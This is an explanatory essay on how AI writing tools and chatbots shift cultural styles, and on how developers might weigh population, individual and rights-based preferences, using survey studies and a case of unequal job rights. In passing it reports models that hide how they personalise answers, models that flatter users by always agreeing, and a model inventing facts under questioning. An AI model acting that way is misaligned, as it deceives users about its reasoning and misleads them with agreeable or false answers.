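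The similarity measure is probably sound here. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that in some studies of change over time it mostly tracks text length. But among studies that compared groups at a single time, using the kind of text-embedding service Agarwal and colleagues used, they rated none as at risk of this problem. The essays were also similar in length across all four groups.

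Later experiments varied the design. In *Fluent but Foreign*, suggestions from an Indian model had a similar effect on Indian writers. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested whole drafts instead of autocomplete. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. They then counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

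| | Shift with the direct draft | Shift with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American participants | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Each figure is the size of the change from the person's unaided email. On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft far from someone's usual style was almost certain to produce a large shift. The researchers also picked the most contrasting drafts they could find, so ordinary products probably have smaller effects. Still, both Americans and Japanese were equally willing to submit emails in a style they wouldn't have used themselves, so the problem isn't specific to Western models.

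The analysis left out the 36% of American participants and 3% of Japanese participants who didn't generate both drafts. Showing people a simple overview of the AI's biases may also help. Sakai and colleagues cite *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) as evidence that people rely less on the AI's suggestions afterwards.

### What can go wrong with adapting

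Sakai and colleagues suggest that an email assistant could instead infer a user's style from their location or earlier edits, but they warn that automatic adaptation can stereotype people. Agarwal and colleagues, who built the PLURAL dataset, also say that a model may stereotype a user if it follows the average for their country, but may flatten real cultural differences if it ignores that average.

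Users may not notice when a model guesses wrongly about them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how demographic stereotypes affect the way models personalise their answers. It cites earlier evidence that models don't disclose this personalisation when asked.

Whether a guess is worth making depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the odds. Suppose 60% of a country's mourners would welcome a prayer, which is worth +1 to them, and an unwanted prayer is worth −3 to the other 40%. A reply without a prayer is worth 0 to everyone. Including a prayer by default then has an average value of

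0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so the chatbot should leave it out, even though most people would like it. In general, guessing is better than staying neutral only when

p > h / (b + h)

where p is the probability that the guess is right, b is the benefit if it is, and h is the harm if it isn't. In this example, p would have to exceed 75%, which nationality alone would rarely justify. Asking whether a prayer would help is worth 0.6, less the annoyance of being asked, so it will usually beat both guessing and staying neutral.

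A mistake in one direction can also do more harm than a mistake in the other. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an overly polite email does an American little harm, while an overly blunt one could seriously offend a Japanese superior. An assistant that doesn't know who is writing could reasonably err on the side of politeness.

### A hard case: unequal rights to a job

Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women in some country believe men should have more right to a job than women, so about 60% of adults agree. A woman there tells a chatbot that her employer plans to give her job to a man with a family to support, and asks what she should do.

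The chatbot could describe the majority's view, telling her that most people around her, including half the women, would probably side with her employer, which is useful to know before she complains. It could also help her act within that view, for example by drafting a tactful request for a transfer if she would rather avoid a fight. Or it could endorse the view and tell her that the man deserves the job more than she does.

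A description only has to be accurate. Helping the user write her request serves a goal she has chosen, and doesn't commit the chatbot to agreeing with her employer. Endorsement means taking a side in a dispute, in this case against the user.

It also matters who could be harmed. A woman who decides to give up her job is making a decision about her own life, however much pressure she is under. If her employer asked the chatbot to write a job advertisement that excluded women, the advertisement would harm people outside the conversation.

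Turning survey answers into training data can blur these distinctions. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't impose their own values on PLURAL. If a respondent strongly believed that men should have more right to jobs than women, their system wrote preferred replies justifying this view. A model trained on those replies learns to endorse the view, although the survey answer shows only that the respondent holds it. Their trained models barely changed on gender egalitarianism, and the researchers leave open whether a larger change would count as faithful representation or as reproducing a harmful bias.

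Pooling people's preferences could exaggerate the majority's view. If 60% of raters side with the employer and 40% do not, RLHF can produce a chatbot that almost always sides with the employer.

### Five policies and their problems

The table shows what the woman might hear under five policies that a developer could adopt.

| Policy | What the chatbot would tell her |
|---|---|
| Match the population (distributional pluralism) | That her employer is right, in 60% of replies |
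| Hold universal rights fixed | That she has an equal right to the job, and how she might defend it |
| Adapt only on request (steerable pluralism) | The model's usual advice, unless she asks for a local perspective |
| Present several views (Overton pluralism) | Both positions, and how common each is |
| Follow the individual | Whatever best fits her own values and aims |

Matching the population has some appeal, because a foreign company has no obvious authority to overrule a society about its own customs. But a majority's opinion doesn't settle whether someone should lose her job, and the people with most to lose may be outvoted. A defender could reply that the model would still give answers in her favour 40% of the time, and that the present defaults impose a foreign majority's opinions instead. That is a reasonable defence of a model that simulates surveys, but a 60% chance of being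 told to give up her job is a poor compromise for this woman.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that observed preferences shouldn't be the target in the first place. They define alignment as changing a model with reference to a distance,

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

where θ is the model's parameters, ω is the target, and f and g put the two on a common scale. In what they call empirical alignment, ω is observed human behaviour, such as raters' choices. In prescriptive alignment, it comes from principles stated in advance.

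Rodemann and colleagues oppose empirical alignment before a model's release because errors in the observations become part of the model and are hard to remove later. A survey can miss part of the population, some people refuse to answer sensitive questions, and others agree with whatever the interviewer says. Unlike ordinary sampling error, these problems don't shrink as the sample grows. In the job example, some women who reject unequal rights might be afraid to tell an interviewer. Rodemann and colleagues also think people are better at stating rational principles than at acting on them.

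But someone has to write the principles, and a handful of people are far less representative than any national survey sample. Rodemann and colleagues' position is less absolute than it first sounds, since they accept that principles can draw on observations and support adjusting models to observed behaviour after release. They argue convincingly that measuring a majority's opinion doesn't justify following it. A company would still need evidence about Brazilians to know how a principle such as "be respectful" applies in Brazil.

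One prescriptive approach is to hold rights fixed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, gives everyone the right to work without distinction of sex. Critics object that developers can pass off their own culture's values as universal. Varshney makes this argument, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) applies it to RLHF. The best answer in this case is that people within the country disagree too. Half the women there reject unequal job rights, and they belong to its culture as much as anyone else does. Much of the purpose of rights is to protect people who have been outvoted. The list of fixed rights should be short, though. Equal access to work doesn't determine how bluntly a woman should speak to her boss, and a developer who treated etiquette as a matter of rights would deserve the criticism.

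Adapting only on request avoids guessing about people, but it leaves the defaults in place for everyone who doesn't ask. The writing experiments suggest that many people will accept those defaults, and an autocomplete tool may offer no way to ask for anything else. Developers could partly fix this by offering a choice when someone first uses the product. They would still need to limit what people can request, because the employer can also ask for a "local perspective".

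Presenting several views lets people make up their own minds. However, the woman may find a balanced debate about whether she deserves her job insulting, and it could make a settled legal question look open. A careful model could state the law first and present several views only on questions of value, though she might still prefer practical help.

Following each individual's preferences serves minorities within a culture best, because people don't have to share their country's majority view to get a suitable answer. But people sometimes want what others have pressured them to want, and a model that always goes along with its users ends up flattering them. If the woman says she ought to step aside, she may mean it, or she may be repeating what her family told her last night. The chatbot can ask her instead of assuming either.

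Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, proposed "personalisation within bounds", which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as letting people adapt a model as long as they don't break certain community rules or values. Something like this seems more workable than any of the five policies alone, though the hard part is deciding who sets the bounds. The chatbot would follow the woman's wishes about her own life and describe local opinion accurately, but wouldn't help her employer exclude women.

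Bounds of this kind prevent misuse but don't make a chatbot tactful. A chatbot could refuse to help any employer exclude women from a job and still console a widower clumsily, and a tactful chatbot might write the employer's advertisement. Reward models did best on CARB's safety questions and worst on its values questions, so a good safety score is a poor guide to cultural sensitivity. Developers should test safety and cultural sensitivity separately in each language, since a combined score could hide a failure in either.

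### What people say they want

Before talking to any chatbots, PRISM's 1,500 participants each wrote two to five sentences as if telling an AI how it should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. The table gives shares of all participants.

| Characteristic | Wanted it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
| Friendliness and care | 23% | Under 1% |
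| Keeping people safe | 21% | 0% |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 12% | 1% |
| Fairness and equality | 12% | 0% |
| Considering varied views and sources | 10% | Under 1% |
| Human-like behaviour | 9% | 5% |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 7% | 3% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 1% | 18% |

People meant different things even by "truthfulness". Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims without "political correctness". A chatbot that reported only the expert consensus would satisfy some of them and seem biased to others.

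The answers averaged only 40 words and nobody could mention everything, so the low percentages aren't evidence that people disagree. Just five people asked for a devout AI, but many more might want a condolence that mentions their faith. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge this limitation but still conclude that RLHF fails to capture what users want, although they didn't train or test a reward model. Their results support the narrower conclusion that some people want an AI that sounds human or has strict guardrails, while others object to these things.

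Many participants also attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". People can't express a rule like that by choosing between two replies. The question may have encouraged such answers by asking how the AI should behave in different contexts.

Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. These regional differences are tentative because the researchers simplified the demographic categories and then tested them on the same data, which Rodemann and colleagues list among the sources of statistical bias. Two people who coded the same answers also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

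The 75 countries counted in PRISM are where participants were born. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who lived in only 35 countries.

People can also ask for one thing and reward another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. The numbers are small, but a rater who sincerely wants the truth could train a model to be less accurate in this way. An expert on Italian comics, by contrast, kept questioning a model until it made something up.

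### Who decides

For now, companies mostly decide whose preferences their models follow. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its model to prefer the reply least likely to offend "a non-western audience". As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, this reduces a wide range of perspectives to one short prompt, and it treats most of humanity as a single audience.

OpenAI took a more detailed position in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On moral questions, a model should recognise that views can depend on culture and should usually avoid taking sides, but it should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. This approach combines several views with a fixed minimum, but it doesn't settle the job case. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether unequal job rights count as such a violation or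 as a question on which the model stays neutral.

Some companies have consulted the public. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The researchers trained one model on the results and compared it with another trained on principles written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well at language and mathematics. However, it was an experimental model, and everyone consulted lived in the United States.

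In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested questions, then compared their views with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some of the parts they disagreed with. The company chose which changes to accept, so in Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

Votes on short principles can also hide disagreement about what the words mean. The Global AI Dialogues, a 2025 study with members of the public in Nigeria, Germany and Japan, found broad agreement that AI should be accessible. In education, however, Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean high-quality output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. A company that only counted votes for "accessible" would have missed this difference.

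In the country where 60% of adults support unequal job rights, even a perfectly representative consultation might produce a principle that favours men. A company that would reject such a principle should say so before it asks people to vote.
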